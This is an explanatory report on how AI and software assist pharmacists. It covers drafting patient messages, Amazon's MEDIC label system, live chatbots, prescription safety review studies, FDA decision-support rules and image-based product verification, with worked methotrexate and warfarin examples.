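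If a doctor mistakenly prescribes methotrexate daily instead of weekly, the pharmacist can't catch the error by comparing the patient's directions with the prescription. The pharmacist has to rely on a drug reference and the patient's record. Doctors prescribe low-dose methotrexate weekly for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, but some cancer regimens use it on consecutive days. So the pharmacist needs to know what the methotrexate is for, and should telephone the prescriber if the record doesn't make that clear.

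If only the message is wrong, the pharmacist changes "daily" to "weekly" and ideally adds the day the patient takes the medicine and a warning not to take it every day. Before signing off, the pharmacist checks that the label has the right frequency. The pharmacy records the error as a near miss.

If the message has already gone out, somebody should telephone the patient as well as sending a corrected version, because she may have read only the first one. The caller should ask how many capsules she has taken and get her urgent medical advice if she has taken extra doses.

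### Studies of AI-written drug advice

It is hard to say how often AI drafts contain errors like this. Much of the published evidence is on models from 2024 or earlier, which newer models have surpassed. The studies also measure quality in ways that don't easily convert to an error rate.

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Supported Instructions for Medication Use* is one of the studies closest to pharmacy work. Researchers wrote 104 outpatient scenarios following Brazil's standard for electronic prescriptions. Between March and September 2024, they tested three prompts on a commercial LLM and the third on an open-source one as well. With the third prompt, 94.3% of the texts were fully or partly acceptable, though a pharmacist would presumably still have to edit the partly acceptable ones. Factual errors were infrequent. The invented details involved medicines to take when symptoms appear,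 perhaps because those directions have to explain when to start and when to stop.

*Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* had 62 health professionals rate instructions without knowing which model had written them. The median score was 88.4 for ChatGPT-4.0 and 66.5 for Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller open model. Llama's median was 79.9 when it could look up patient leaflets before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, but the difference between the two versions of Llama was not statistically significant.

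The spread of the scores matters as much to a reviewer as the median. For the small model without leaflets, the middle half of the ratings covered about 51 points, compared with 23 for ChatGPT-4.0. When a model varies that much, a pharmacist can't safely assume from several good drafts that the next one will be good.

Drug Topics' *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Indiana clinical pharmacist Diyaben Patel, reports a much harsher result from a study she co-authored. Only 17.5% of pharmacy students judged a chatbot's answer to a drug question clinically usable without changes. The study was a classroom exercise, so this figure does not estimate how often chatbots are wrong.

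The figures of 94.3% and 17.5% are less contradictory than they look, because a text can be partly acceptable and still need changes before a patient reads it. The students' question is more relevant to a pharmacy that wants to send messages without reading them first, while partly acceptable text may save some work for one that wants drafts to edit.

Fewer studies compare models directly with pharmacists. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 averaged 8.77 on medication consultation questions and licensed pharmacists averaged 9.50. GPT-4 was much further behind when it had to find faults in prescriptions. This suggests that a model's good answers to general questions are weak evidence that it would notice a problem with a particular patient's medicine.

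Averages also don't show how serious the errors are. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* describes a study in which dermatologists approved 98.87% of ChatGPT's medication suggestions but also found mistakes about the route (how the drug should enter the body). These mistakes could be trivial or dangerous, depending on the drug.

The California board cites an unnamed 2024 study as finding that 66% of inaccurate chatbot answers could harm a patient who followed them. People could easily misread this as the share of all answers. If one answer in 20 were inaccurate, about one in 30 of all answers would be potentially harmful. That rate would still be worrying for a pharmacy that answers thousands of questions a week.

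The studies of AI-drafted portal replies mainly recorded whether clinicians used the drafts and how much they edited them. Neither is a good measure of accuracy, because a clinician might rewrite a correct draft that sounds cold, and reviewers sometimes approve drafts with errors.

### Amazon Pharmacy's system for label directions

Amazon's MEDIC study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2024, is probably the most detailed public account of AI-written directions in a working pharmacy. Its models are now outdated, but its design is still instructive.

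MEDIC produces directions in three steps and uses a language model only in the second. First, rules turn the prescriber's shorthand into plain English. Next, a small language model picks out the parts of the direction, such as the dose and frequency. The team trained it on 1,000 directions labelled by experts and 10,000 artificial ones made by recombining their parts. Finally, ordinary software assembles the parts into a standard sentence and fills some gaps from a catalogue of medicines.

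MEDIC stops without making a suggestion in any of these cases:

- a part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet
- a part has more than one value
- there is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one
- there is no frequency
- the medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose

These rules might not stop a "once daily" direction for methotrexate. The direction has exactly one frequency, and it would conflict with the catalogue only if the catalogue listed a frequency for methotrexate. MEDIC's other function, which flags differences between the typed directions and the prescriber's, should catch the error.

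Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two alternatives on 1,200 prescriptions. Human reviewers counted the suggestions that would have caused a near miss if a technician had accepted them. The best version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose LLM, was given ten examples to follow and produced 4.38 times as many of these suggestions as MEDIC. A model the team trained on 1.5 million past directions produced 1.51 times as many as MEDIC.

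MEDIC made suggestions for about 80% of prescriptions. On those, the model trained on 1.5 million directions made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. But that model also made suggestions for the remaining, harder fifth, with high confidence even when they were wrong. By these ratios, roughly three-fifths of its errors came from prescriptions for which MEDIC made no suggestion. MEDIC therefore made fewer errors overall largely because it left difficult cases to a technician.

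Pharmacists also judged that Claude's suggestions included 5.87 times as many clinically severe near misses as MEDIC's, though there were so few such cases that the plausible range ran from 2.1 to 19. One was the extra insulin dose, which could have been lethal. All of these models predate the paper's publication, so the ratios are weak evidence of how a current LLM would do. Amazon also kept the absolute error rates confidential, so readers can't tell whether 4.38 times as many errors means a handful per thousand prescriptions or far more.

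When Amazon put MEDIC into live use, near misses fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). Technicians accepted 28.5% more of the suggestions than under the previous system and made 44.3% fewer edits to those they accepted. Better suggestions would explain both changes, but so would technicians trusting the suggestions more and checking them less. Bayati told Stanford University (2025) that near misses can serve as a proxy for errors, which assumes that pharmacists were still catching about the same share of errors.

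In a test on old records, MEDIC's flagging function caught 95.1% of the errors in directions that pharmacists had sent back for correction. The test used only errors that pharmacists had already caught, so it could not measure how well MEDIC finds the ones they miss. The researchers report that the function performed differently in live use, and attribute this to unpredictable human behaviour, system limits and poor data.

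The study covered only electronic prescriptions with single-line directions, which make up more than 98% of Amazon Pharmacy's directions. It excluded directions like "one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime", which have two doses and two frequencies and are more prone to error. The researchers also had no feedback from patients, so they could not establish whether people understood the finished labels.

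Amazon has since extended generative AI to other parts of the pharmacy. Maginative's *Amazon Bets on AI to Enhance Pharmacy Experience* describes a model that extracts details such as dose and frequency into separate fields, and reports a 90% cut in processing time. Faster processing could give pharmacists more time for each check, or just more prescriptions to check.

### When the AI answers live

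With a live chatbot or voice agent, a pharmacist can approve the system's behavior in advance but has no drafts to send, edit or reject. Besides limiting its topics, the pharmacist can decide which sources it should use and which words should make it stop and bring in a person. Staff can also test it with questions designed to provoke each of the seven kinds of error. But real patients will phrase things in ways nobody tested, so an agent set to respond to "swollen lips" may not react to a caller who says her mouth "feels fat".

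On telephone calls, the agent may confuse drugs whose names sound alike, such as hydralazine, for blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, for itching and anxiety. It may then give a fluent and accurate answer about the wrong drug, and the caller has no written text to reread. The transcript may also contain the wrong name, so a pharmacist who reads it later might not notice the error without playing the recording.

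A live agent has an advantage over a drafted message because it can ask questions. In Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, the chatbot asks patients about symptoms, side effects, changes in their health and other medicines before it decides on a renewal (Dinsmore & Shohl, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, 2026). It refers any problems to a human clinician. Asking about other medicines could reveal the antidepressant that was missing from the pharmacy's list.

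Utah also requires human review of a live system, at least at first. No one reviews the conversation as it happens, but the resulting renewal can be held for review. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system may renew that class by itself. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the trial to stop. The state refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

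Holding the renewal protects a patient from a wrong prescription, but she can still act on wrong advice from the chatbot before anyone reads the transcript. For example, the chatbot might tell her to take a double dose after missing one.

A pharmacy could go further and have the agent collect the question, promise a reply from a pharmacist, and draft that reply for review. Patients would wait longer for an answer, which would be fine for a question about storing tablets, but a caller with swollen lips needs to hear at once that she should get emergency help.

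2 Minute Medicine reports that Amazon has already opened its health assistant to all US customers, who can get live answers about symptoms, medicines and test results. The assistant also connects to Amazon Pharmacy. It uses several AI agents, meant to cross-check outputs and reduce invented answers. This may well remove some errors, but agents that all use the same outdated medication list could all give the same bad advice.

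The new legal duties for chatbots do little to fill this gap. AB 3030 requires disclaimers in the settings it covers. Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots* describes another part of AB 1979, which applies the state's medical confidentiality law to any business that offers consumers a chatbot for managing a medical condition. This protects the information patients share but doesn't require anyone to check the chatbot's replies.

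### California's inquiry into patient consultation

The California board has also been examining whether technology can help pharmacists counsel patients, which the state calls consultation. Pharmacies sometimes fail to meet the consultation rules even without AI. Inspectors found violations in 135 (9%) of 1,501 routine pharmacy inspections between July 2025 and May 2026. Some pharmacies had failed to counsel patients, and others had sent out medicines without the required written notice that consultation was available.

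The California State Board of Pharmacy voted in January 2026 to hold listening sessions, which its *Enforcement and Compounding Committee Report* (2026) summarises. Ninety pharmacists attended four sessions, and nine consumers attended the only one held for the public. One of the nine questions put to pharmacists was whether technology can assist in "identifying, documenting, and providing patient consultation".

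The pharmacists agreed that technology can help with patient counselling. Many wanted software that distinguishes truly new prescriptions from routine renewals and flags high-risk drugs that always warrant a conversation. They also supported secure text messages, video consultations, and codes on bottles that link to educational videos. The summary includes no proposal for AI to do the counselling itself.

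They most often mentioned operational obstacles, such as understaffing, heavy workloads and long queues. Software that drafts messages might free up some time, but it would not provide a private room or a second pharmacist. The consumers had similar complaints. Some pharmacies let patients sign a keypad and leave without speaking to a pharmacist, and one patient who has medicines delivered typically gets only written information.

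The participants were volunteers, and nine consumers can't represent the state, so the sessions are better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

Committee members agreed that technology should identify high-risk medicines and new prescriptions. They thought that patients who have already had a medicine should not need a consultation unless the pharmacist decides otherwise. They also considered letting pharmacies set more of their own approach. The committee's next meeting was due on 1 October 2026.

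Software that sorts prescriptions in this way would greatly influence who gets counselled. Suppose a patient has taken methotrexate for a year and her doctor raises the weekly dose. If the software classes the prescription as a routine renewal, nobody may talk to her about the change, and a wrong message or label is more likely to go unchallenged.

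## Checking whether the prescription is safe for the patient

Drug utilization review (DUR) is supposed to catch mistakes in the prescription itself, like the doctor's order for daily methotrexate. The pharmacist has to decide whether the prescription makes sense for a patient they may know only from an incomplete record.

### The steps of a review

Pharmacists work in different orders, but a thorough DUR goes roughly like this:

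1. Read the patient's profile for age, allergies, illnesses and current medicines, and ask the patient about anything that looks out of date.
2. Work out what the drug is for. American prescriptions often omit the diagnosis, so the pharmacist may have to infer it or ask.
3. Check the dose, form and length of treatment. A normal adult dose can be too much for someone with weak kidneys, and a large tablet is no use to someone who can't swallow it.
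4. Compare the drug with the patient's allergies and illnesses.
5. Compare it with the patient's other medicines, including those bought without a prescription. Someone who takes acetaminophen for pain may not realise that a cold remedy contains it too.
6. Decide whether any problem matters for this patient. The pharmacist can then dispense the drug, advise the patient, ask the prescriber for a change or refuse to fill the prescription, and should record the reason.

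Software helps most with checking the drug against limits, allergies and other medicines. It helps much less when the patient's profile is wrong or nobody has written down why the patient needs the drug.

The possible problems also go beyond the seven in the federal Medicaid rule. Yang and colleagues list 14 types of prescription error, including a dose at the wrong time of day, the wrong fluid for diluting an injection, and a drug that would work but is a worse choice than another. The last of these would be hard to cover with a simple rule.

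### Fixed rules, statistical models and LLMs

Most pharmacy screening software uses fixed rules. One rule might raise an alert whenever a patient's profile contains two drugs that interact. Others compare the dose with a maximum, or the drug with the patient's recorded allergies. The software applies each rule the same way every time, and the pharmacist can look up the reason for it.

Such rules do some good. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, cite an analysis of 68 trials in which rule-based software improved doctors' prescribing behaviour by 4.4%. But the rules also produce many alerts that don't matter. A typical interaction rule doesn't account for whether the patient has taken both drugs safely for three years, or whether the doctor has already arranged a blood test.

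The same researchers report that doctors ignore or override as many as 95% of safety alerts, though pharmacists may behave differently. A clinician could dismiss 95 alerts out of 100 and be right every time, but alert fatigue can lead them to dismiss a serious one too.

A statistical model can check orders without a list of dangerous combinations. Developers train it on past orders, from which it learns the drugs, doses and frequencies that are usual for a given kind of patient. It then flags new orders that look improbable. If only 3 of 10,000 past methotrexate orders for rheumatoid arthritis were for daily use, the model would estimate the probability of a daily order at 0.03% and probably flag it.

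A model that flags unusual orders may flag a correct but uncommon dose for a rare disease. It may also miss a mistake that local doctors make regularly, because its training data contain many examples of it.

An LLM can process the whole record as text, including notes that fixed rules can't use, and give a conclusion with reasons. It might connect a drug with a blood result from last month and a fall mentioned in a nurse's note. However, it can also include a made-up fact, fail to account for an entry, or produce a different conclusion when run again on the same record, and its reasons may be just as well written when they are wrong.

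### An antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin

Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes 5 mg of warfarin a day because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. A doctor at an urgent care clinic diagnoses a bladder infection and prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, twice daily for a week. The drug can treat the infection, the dose is normal, and the label is correct.

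The problem is that sulfamethoxazole inhibits the liver enzyme that breaks down the more potent form of warfarin. When someone takes a drug regularly, the average level in the blood eventually settles at

average level = dose rate ÷ clearance

where clearance is the volume of blood from which the body removes the drug in a given time. If the antibiotic reduced clearance by a quarter, the level would head towards 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33 times what it was. She would have a third more warfarin in her blood without taking a single extra tablet.

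The effect varies a lot between patients, so doctors measure it with the international normalised ratio (INR), a test of how slowly blood clots. Most people who take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat aim for an INR between 2 and 3. This antibiotic can raise the INR well above 3 within days, and the patient may bleed seriously.

Fixed rules handle this case well if the record is complete, because the interaction is well known and both drugs are on her medication list. If the patient gets her warfarin from another pharmacy and it isn't recorded, the pharmacy's software won't raise an alert, although her insurer's system might if it paid for both drugs. A statistical model could easily pass the prescription, since this is an ordinary antibiotic at an ordinary dose.

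An LLM with access to the full record might also flag that her last INR was already 2.9 and that her next test is four weeks away, and suggest a different antibiotic. It might also recommend stopping the warfarin, which would lower her risk of bleeding but raise her risk of stroke.

The pharmacist should ask whether the patient still takes warfarin and has noticed any bleeding or bruising, then call the doctor. Nitrofurantoin, another antibiotic, treats many bladder infections and usually has little effect on warfarin, but her kidneys must work well enough for her to take it. If only the original antibiotic is suitable, the doctor can lower the warfarin dose and test her INR within a few days. Someone also has to reconsider the warfarin dose after the course ends, because her clearance of warfarin will recover and the lower dose may then protect her too little against clots.

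If the doctor had already arranged all this, the pharmacist could reasonably override the alert. But resolving the warfarin problem may not make the prescription safe. Trimethoprim can raise potassium, and if she also takes lisinopril for blood pressure, the two drugs together can raise it enough to disturb the heart.

### An LLM on real NHS records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) compared how often an LLM found a problem with how often it got the whole case right. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 that they could run inside a secure system. They gave it the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, England, and asked it to identify problems with each patient's medicines and propose a specific action. An experienced clinician then marked its answers for 277 patients.

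This review covered everything the patient takes, rather than checking one new prescription before dispensing, but both tasks need much the same reasoning.

The clinician found that 206 patients had a problem that needed action, and the LLM had flagged all of them, a sensitivity of 100%. Of the 71 patients without such a problem, it correctly left 59 unflagged, a specificity of 83.1%.

The results were much worse for whole cases. The LLM identified all the issues correctly in 121 of the 206 patients with problems, and proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly left alone, it got 130 of 277 cases right, or 46.9%. That rate slightly overstates the system's performance because it includes patients who needed no action. Among patients who had a problem, the rate was about 34% (71 of 206).

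Even the perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate. The clinician worked alone and could see the LLM's answers while judging each case, which may have encouraged agreement. To test this, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. Patients it had originally flagged were flagged again 96.4% of the time, but those it had cleared stayed clear only 62.9% of the time. From these rates, they calculated that the model's inconsistency should limit its accuracy on the yes-or-no question to about 87.8%, yet the clinician had agreed with it 95.7% of the time.

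The mistakes were mostly not the kind that people expect from LLMs. Of 178 failures, 25 (14%) were factual, such as a claim that a brand of heart medicine contained clopidogrel, which prevents clots. In the other 153, the model had failed to fit its knowledge to the patient or to how care works. Some examples:

- A woman was taking ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg together, because no single tablet provides 3.75 mg. The LLM called this a duplicate and recommended stopping one.
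- A frail 80-year-old woman had come off four heart medicines nine months earlier. The LLM recommended restarting all of them, which might have suited a younger patient.
- For a woman whose contraceptive pill was a poor choice because of her weight, the LLM recommended stopping the pill first and discussing alternatives afterwards. She could have become pregnant in the meantime.

A pharmacist can check a factual claim about clopidogrel in a drug reference within a minute. The advice to restart four heart medicines is harder to reject because it agrees with the guidelines, and the pharmacist needs to know why the patient stopped taking the medicines.

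A clinician judged that, if someone had followed the advice without review, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm because the LLM recommended stopping verapamil immediately without accounting for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate.

The study's design probably understated the model's ability. The model had only coded data, with no free-text notes, and couldn't consult a drug reference or request more information. The instructions also pushed it to recommend decisive action. Larger and newer models might well do better. But the model's average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more, and pharmacists most need help with the latter group.

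### Tying each warning to a source

One way to address the unreliability of LLMs is to make them work from a database that people can inspect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, PharmGraph-Auditor, in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*.

The system first uses LLMs to extract facts from drug documents. It puts numerical limits, such as the maximum dose for patients with weak kidneys, into tables. Relationships, such as which ingredients belong to which allergy class, go into a network of linked entries. It stores each fact with the passage it came from.

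To check a prescription, an LLM breaks the job into small questions, such as those about dose and interactions. Ordinary software, not the LLM, then writes the database queries. For doses, a decision tree selects the rule that best fits the patient, or a more general rule if there is no exact match. Finally, an LLM writes a report that links each finding to its source. If the dose depends on kidney function and the record has no kidney results, the report should list them as missing instead of relying on a guess.

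The researchers tested this on the records of 100 hospital inpatients, with five checks on each. Of the 500 checks, 37 involved a real problem. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Reviewer | Problems found (of 37) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist working from memory | 17 | 0 |
| The hospital's existing rule-based software | 25 | 23 |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 |

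PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the hospital's old rules, but it raised far fewer false alarms. It also found most of the problems that depended on a patient's age, kidney function or similar characteristics, all of which the rules missed. Since it found only one more problem in total, it must have missed some that the rules caught, so a hospital that replaced the rules with PharmGraph-Auditor could lose some protection.

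The answer key may favour PharmGraph-Auditor because the same senior pharmacist produced the key in a second review, with help from the system's own database. If the database lacked a warning, the pharmacist may have missed the problem too, and the system's miss would not be counted as an error. The comparison with a pharmacist's memory is also rather artificial, since pharmacists normally look things up.

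Sources help pharmacists check the warnings displayed, but don't help them notice if any are missing. In a separate test, the system extracted only about 85% of the facts an expert had found in the documents. Warnings with sources can also be wrong. The system repeatedly flagged saline as a drug without a valid purpose, because package leaflets don't mention that hospitals use it to flush drips and dissolve other drugs.

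### Comparing pharmacists, AI and both together

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested whether pharmacists do better with an LLM than without one, using 213 past prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. Two junior pharmacists reviewed each prescription, one unaided and the other with an LLM's alerts. Each pharmacist worked unaided on about half of the prescriptions. Senior pharmacists who had not seen any of the results judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

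| | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught (of 62) | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| False alarms (of 151 appropriate prescriptions) | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Correct overall (of 213) | 176 (82.6%) | 198 (93.0%) | 207 (97.2%) |

The combination did best overall because the pharmacists dismissed 10 of the AI's 15 false alarms. The AI had already flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the pharmacists had none left to catch. They also dismissed one genuine alert, which means 10 of their 11 overrides were correct. This is a good example of why a high override rate isn't bad in itself.

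The comparison might differ with more experienced pharmacists. The two in the study had only one or two years' experience and missed 45% of the problems when they worked alone.

The study provides very little evidence about cases like the warfarin one. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug didn't fit the recorded diagnosis, and none of the 213 contained a clinically significant interaction. The software checked each prescription by itself, without previous medicines, allergies or kidney results, so it could not have connected a new antibiotic with warfarin on an earlier prescription.

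Drug interactions may be a weak point. Without reference material, the LLM made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions, and in 16 of these cases it invented an interaction. When the researchers supplied the package leaflets, the number of prescriptions with false statements fell to 10, but eight of those errors still involved interactions.

False alarms would also matter more in a pharmacy where fewer prescriptions have problems. In this sample 29% did, and 62 of the AI's 77 alerts were right. If only 50 of 1,000 prescriptions had a problem, and the software caught all 50 but wrongly flagged 10% of the other 950, it would raise 145 alerts, and only about a third would be right. The software would be just as accurate as before, but pharmacists would have much more reason to ignore it.

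Ong and colleagues tested harder cases and got less clear results. Six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed 40 written cases based on complex hospital patients, containing 91 errors in total. The pharmacists averaged 46% accuracy alone and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024. The overall difference between pharmacists alone, AI alone and the two together was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

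The pharmacists and AI together found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, compared with 52% for the AI alone. But the pharmacists' accuracy on dosing errors fell from 52% to 43% when they had the AI's help. The researchers suggest that wrong advice may have misled them, as it has misled radiologists in other research. Automation bias is one possible explanation.

Neither study shows what happens in a working pharmacy, where the pharmacist is busy and often interrupted but can ask the patient questions. Normand and colleagues describe the closest live evidence, a trial of 39,849 visits to doctors' clinics in Nairobi in which an LLM warned clinicians about possible mistakes. Clinicians with the LLM made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but patients' own reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly. Reducing treatment errors may not measurably improve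 patients' health, at least in the short term.

### Why exam results don't settle the question

LLMs can already outscore pharmacists on written tests of prescription review. Yang and colleagues gave 100 questions from their benchmark, RxBench, to 18 models and 27 hospital pharmacists in China. On questions with one correct answer, the best model scored 94.1%, compared with 90.2% for the most senior group of pharmacists.

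The short-answer questions were closer to real work, because the reviewer had to find the fault in a prescription and propose a remedy. Everyone did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro came top with 0.431 out of 1, while the most senior pharmacists averaged 0.322 and the most junior 0.245. The score was

total = 0.4 × error type + 0.6 × proposed remedy

and an answer that named the wrong type of error got zero. This rule probably explains part of the low scores. Someone who noticed that a dose was dangerous for a patient with kidney disease could call it a dosing error when the answer key called it an unsuitable patient group, and get nothing for it. The pharmacists also took the test without reference books. These results are good evidence that LLMs know a lot of pharmacology, but weaker evidence about who would protect patients better.

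Exam questions also normally include every fact needed for the answer, whereas a pharmacy's record may lack kidney results or list a drug that the patient has stopped taking. Zhu and colleagues' system found 95% of the errors in a set of more than 1,000 artificial prescriptions and 70% of those in the hospital records. The artificial errors were probably easier to find, because an LLM had written them to contradict the package leaflets.

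Another difficulty is that prescribers often have good reasons they don't write down. A 10 mg dose of amitriptyline looks far too low for depression, but doctors commonly prescribe it for nerve pain. Rx Strategist, an early LLM system, flagged any dose that differed from the standard one, because the prescriptions contained no detailed patient history (Phan, Nguyen et al., 2024). This is cautious, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions to the pharmacist.

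Finally, small tests can't rule out rare fatal errors. If researchers see no fatal errors in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with the usual 95% confidence. None of the LLM's failures in the NHS study seemed likely to kill anyone, but with 277 patients the true rate could be as high as about 1%, though it is probably far lower. A pharmacy that checks 500 prescriptions a day would want much better evidence before it relied on the software alone. To lower that upper limit to one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 cases without a fatal error.

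### When decision software counts as a medical device

In the United States, whether a pharmacist can check the software's reasoning also affects how the government regulates the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. Developers of excluded software do not need FDA review before they sell it.

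To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about care. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). This is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when deciding how to treat a particular patient.

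Conventional interaction alerts fit fairly easily into the category of software that supports a professional. CITI Program, a training provider, lists interaction and allergy alerts among the functions that typically qualify. The pharmacist can usually also look up the rule behind the alert.

The basis for an LLM's recommendation is harder to review. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends what developers should disclose so that professionals can do this review. For the warfarin patient, a useful explanation would show the INR result and its date, the drug reference, and any information missing from the record. Fluent reasons alone would not be enough, because an LLM generates its explanation the same way it generates its recommendation, and the explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. A pharmacist can check the evidence the LLM cites, but not whether the LLM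 ignored something else.

FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding. One important change is that FDA now plans to ease enforcement of the device rules for some software that gives a professional a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). FDA describes the policy in a presentation as covering cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. A program that recommends one antibiotic for the warfarin patient might benefit, but only if the alternatives were unsuitable.

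Lawyers mostly describe the revision as modest. Covington does not consider it a fundamental move towards deregulation. FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the 6 January text never specifically mentions AI. They also note that FDA issued it without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

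The criterion about independent review applies to the software's design and intended use, so a product can qualify even if busy pharmacists rarely open the explanation. Pharmacy law still requires the pharmacist to review the prescription.

The exclusion also depends on who uses the software. FDA still applies its device policies to patient and caregiver software functions that meet the definition of a device. An LLM that warns a pharmacist about combining warfarin with an antibiotic may therefore fall outside device regulation, while a chatbot that gives a patient the same warning may fall within it.

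## Checking the product by image and barcode

A prescription can pass every safety check and the patient can still receive the wrong tablets. Product verification checks whether the container holds what the prescription calls for. It is much narrower than drug utilization review (DUR) because there is only one right answer. Pharmacists used to inspect the open bottle, but many now work from a barcode scan and a set of photographs.

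### What each step can catch

Suppose a patient takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis and a 1 mg folic acid tablet every day to reduce the methotrexate's side effects. Both drugs often come as small, round, yellow tablets. Her folic acid is due for a refill.

The technician scans the barcode on the stock bottle. The barcode contains the national drug code, a number that identifies the manufacturer, the product and the package size. The software compares this code with the one on the prescription record and raises a warning if they differ. This works very well if the technician has picked up methotrexate by mistake, because the codes differ even when the tablets look alike.

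The technician then counts the tablets and takes the photographs. The pharmacist compares the shape, colour and imprint (the code stamped on the tablet) in the picture of the tablets with those in a stock image, a reference picture of the correct drug. Finally, the pharmacist compares the label with the prescription.

The barcode identifies the bottle but not the tablets inside it. Suppose somebody put uncollected methotrexate tablets into the folic acid bottle. The barcode will match and the label will be right. Only the photograph can reveal the mistake, and only if the imprints are legible. If five methotrexate tablets lie face down among 90 folic acid tablets, the bottle could pass all three steps, and the patient might take methotrexate several days in a row.

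| Mistake | Barcode scan | Photograph against stock image | Label against prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strength taken off the shelf | Caught | Usually caught | Missed |
| Wrong tablets in a correctly labelled stock bottle | Missed | Caught if they look different | Missed |
| One bottle scanned, another one poured | Missed | Caught if the tablets look different | Missed |
| 28 tablets instead of 30 | Missed | Caught if every tablet is visible | Missed |
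| Labels swapped between two patients on the same drug | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong strength typed into the computer | Missed | Missed | Caught only against the prescriber's original order |
| Tablets spoiled by heat | Missed | Usually missed | Missed |

The typing error is hard to catch with these checks because the scan and the stock image both depend on the typed record. If the technician enters 100 mg instead of 50 mg, the system will accept only the 100 mg bottle and will show the pharmacist a picture of a 100 mg tablet.

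### How software recognises a tablet

Software can also compare the photograph with the expected drug. It first finds each tablet in the picture and crops out the background. A neural network, trained on photographs of known tablets, then gives the image a score for every drug it has learned. A common way of turning the scores into confidence levels is

confidence in a drug = e^(that drug's score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the drugs

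If a yellow tablet scores 5 for folic acid, 4 for methotrexate and 1 for the only other drug in the system, the confidence levels are about 72%, 27% and 1%. A pharmacy that requires 95% confidence before the software can pass a tablet would send this one to a person.

The confidence levels always add up to 100% across the drugs the network has learned, with no option for "none of these". An unfamiliar tablet can therefore get a high score for whichever known drug it resembles most. Pharmacies often receive unfamiliar tablets because they switch between generic manufacturers, and a new supplier's folic acid may have a different shape and imprint.

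Some systems instead measure how closely a tablet resembles a reference photograph and reject it if no photograph is close enough. Staff can add a new product by adding its picture. But one clean studio photograph may not be much help in identifying a chipped tablet under a bright lamp. ePillID, a public test collection that researchers released in 2020, has about 13,000 images of 4,902 kinds of pill, and most of the pill faces in it have only one reference image. The best model the researchers tested did well overall but still confused some of the most similar pills.

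Accuracy figures for this software depend on the task and on whether errors are counted per tablet or per bottle. Picking one drug out of thousands is harder than confirming that a tablet is the one prescribed, so a result from the first task may understate performance on the second. If software wrongly flags one correct tablet in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one tablet in about 8.6% of correctly filled 90-tablet bottles (1 − 0.999^90).

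High accuracy can also mean very little when errors are rare. If one bottle in 1,000 contains the wrong drug, software that passes every bottle is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the wrong ones. A pharmacy would learn more from the share of wrong bottles the software stops and the share of correct bottles it stops by mistake. The confidence score is useful only if pharmacists respond to it sensibly, and researchers have tested separately whether they do.

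### Ohio's rule on checking from photographs

Ohio allows a pharmacist to make the final check without handling the bottle. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Electronic product verification* (2026), in force since 19 August, calls this a "non-physical dispensation". The rule doesn't mention AI or image recognition. A pharmacy could presumably add a pill classifier to its system, but a pharmacist would still have to make the check.

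The system must scan barcodes, and staff may not type the numbers in by hand. The board can waive the barcode requirement if the system has another way to ensure accuracy. The pharmacist must be able to see full-colour images, with a resolution of at least 300 pixels per inch, that show:

- the label on the container
- the full quantity dispensed
- the stock bottle, or the container and label of any medicine that the pharmacy had returned to stock
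- the markings on the tablets or capsules
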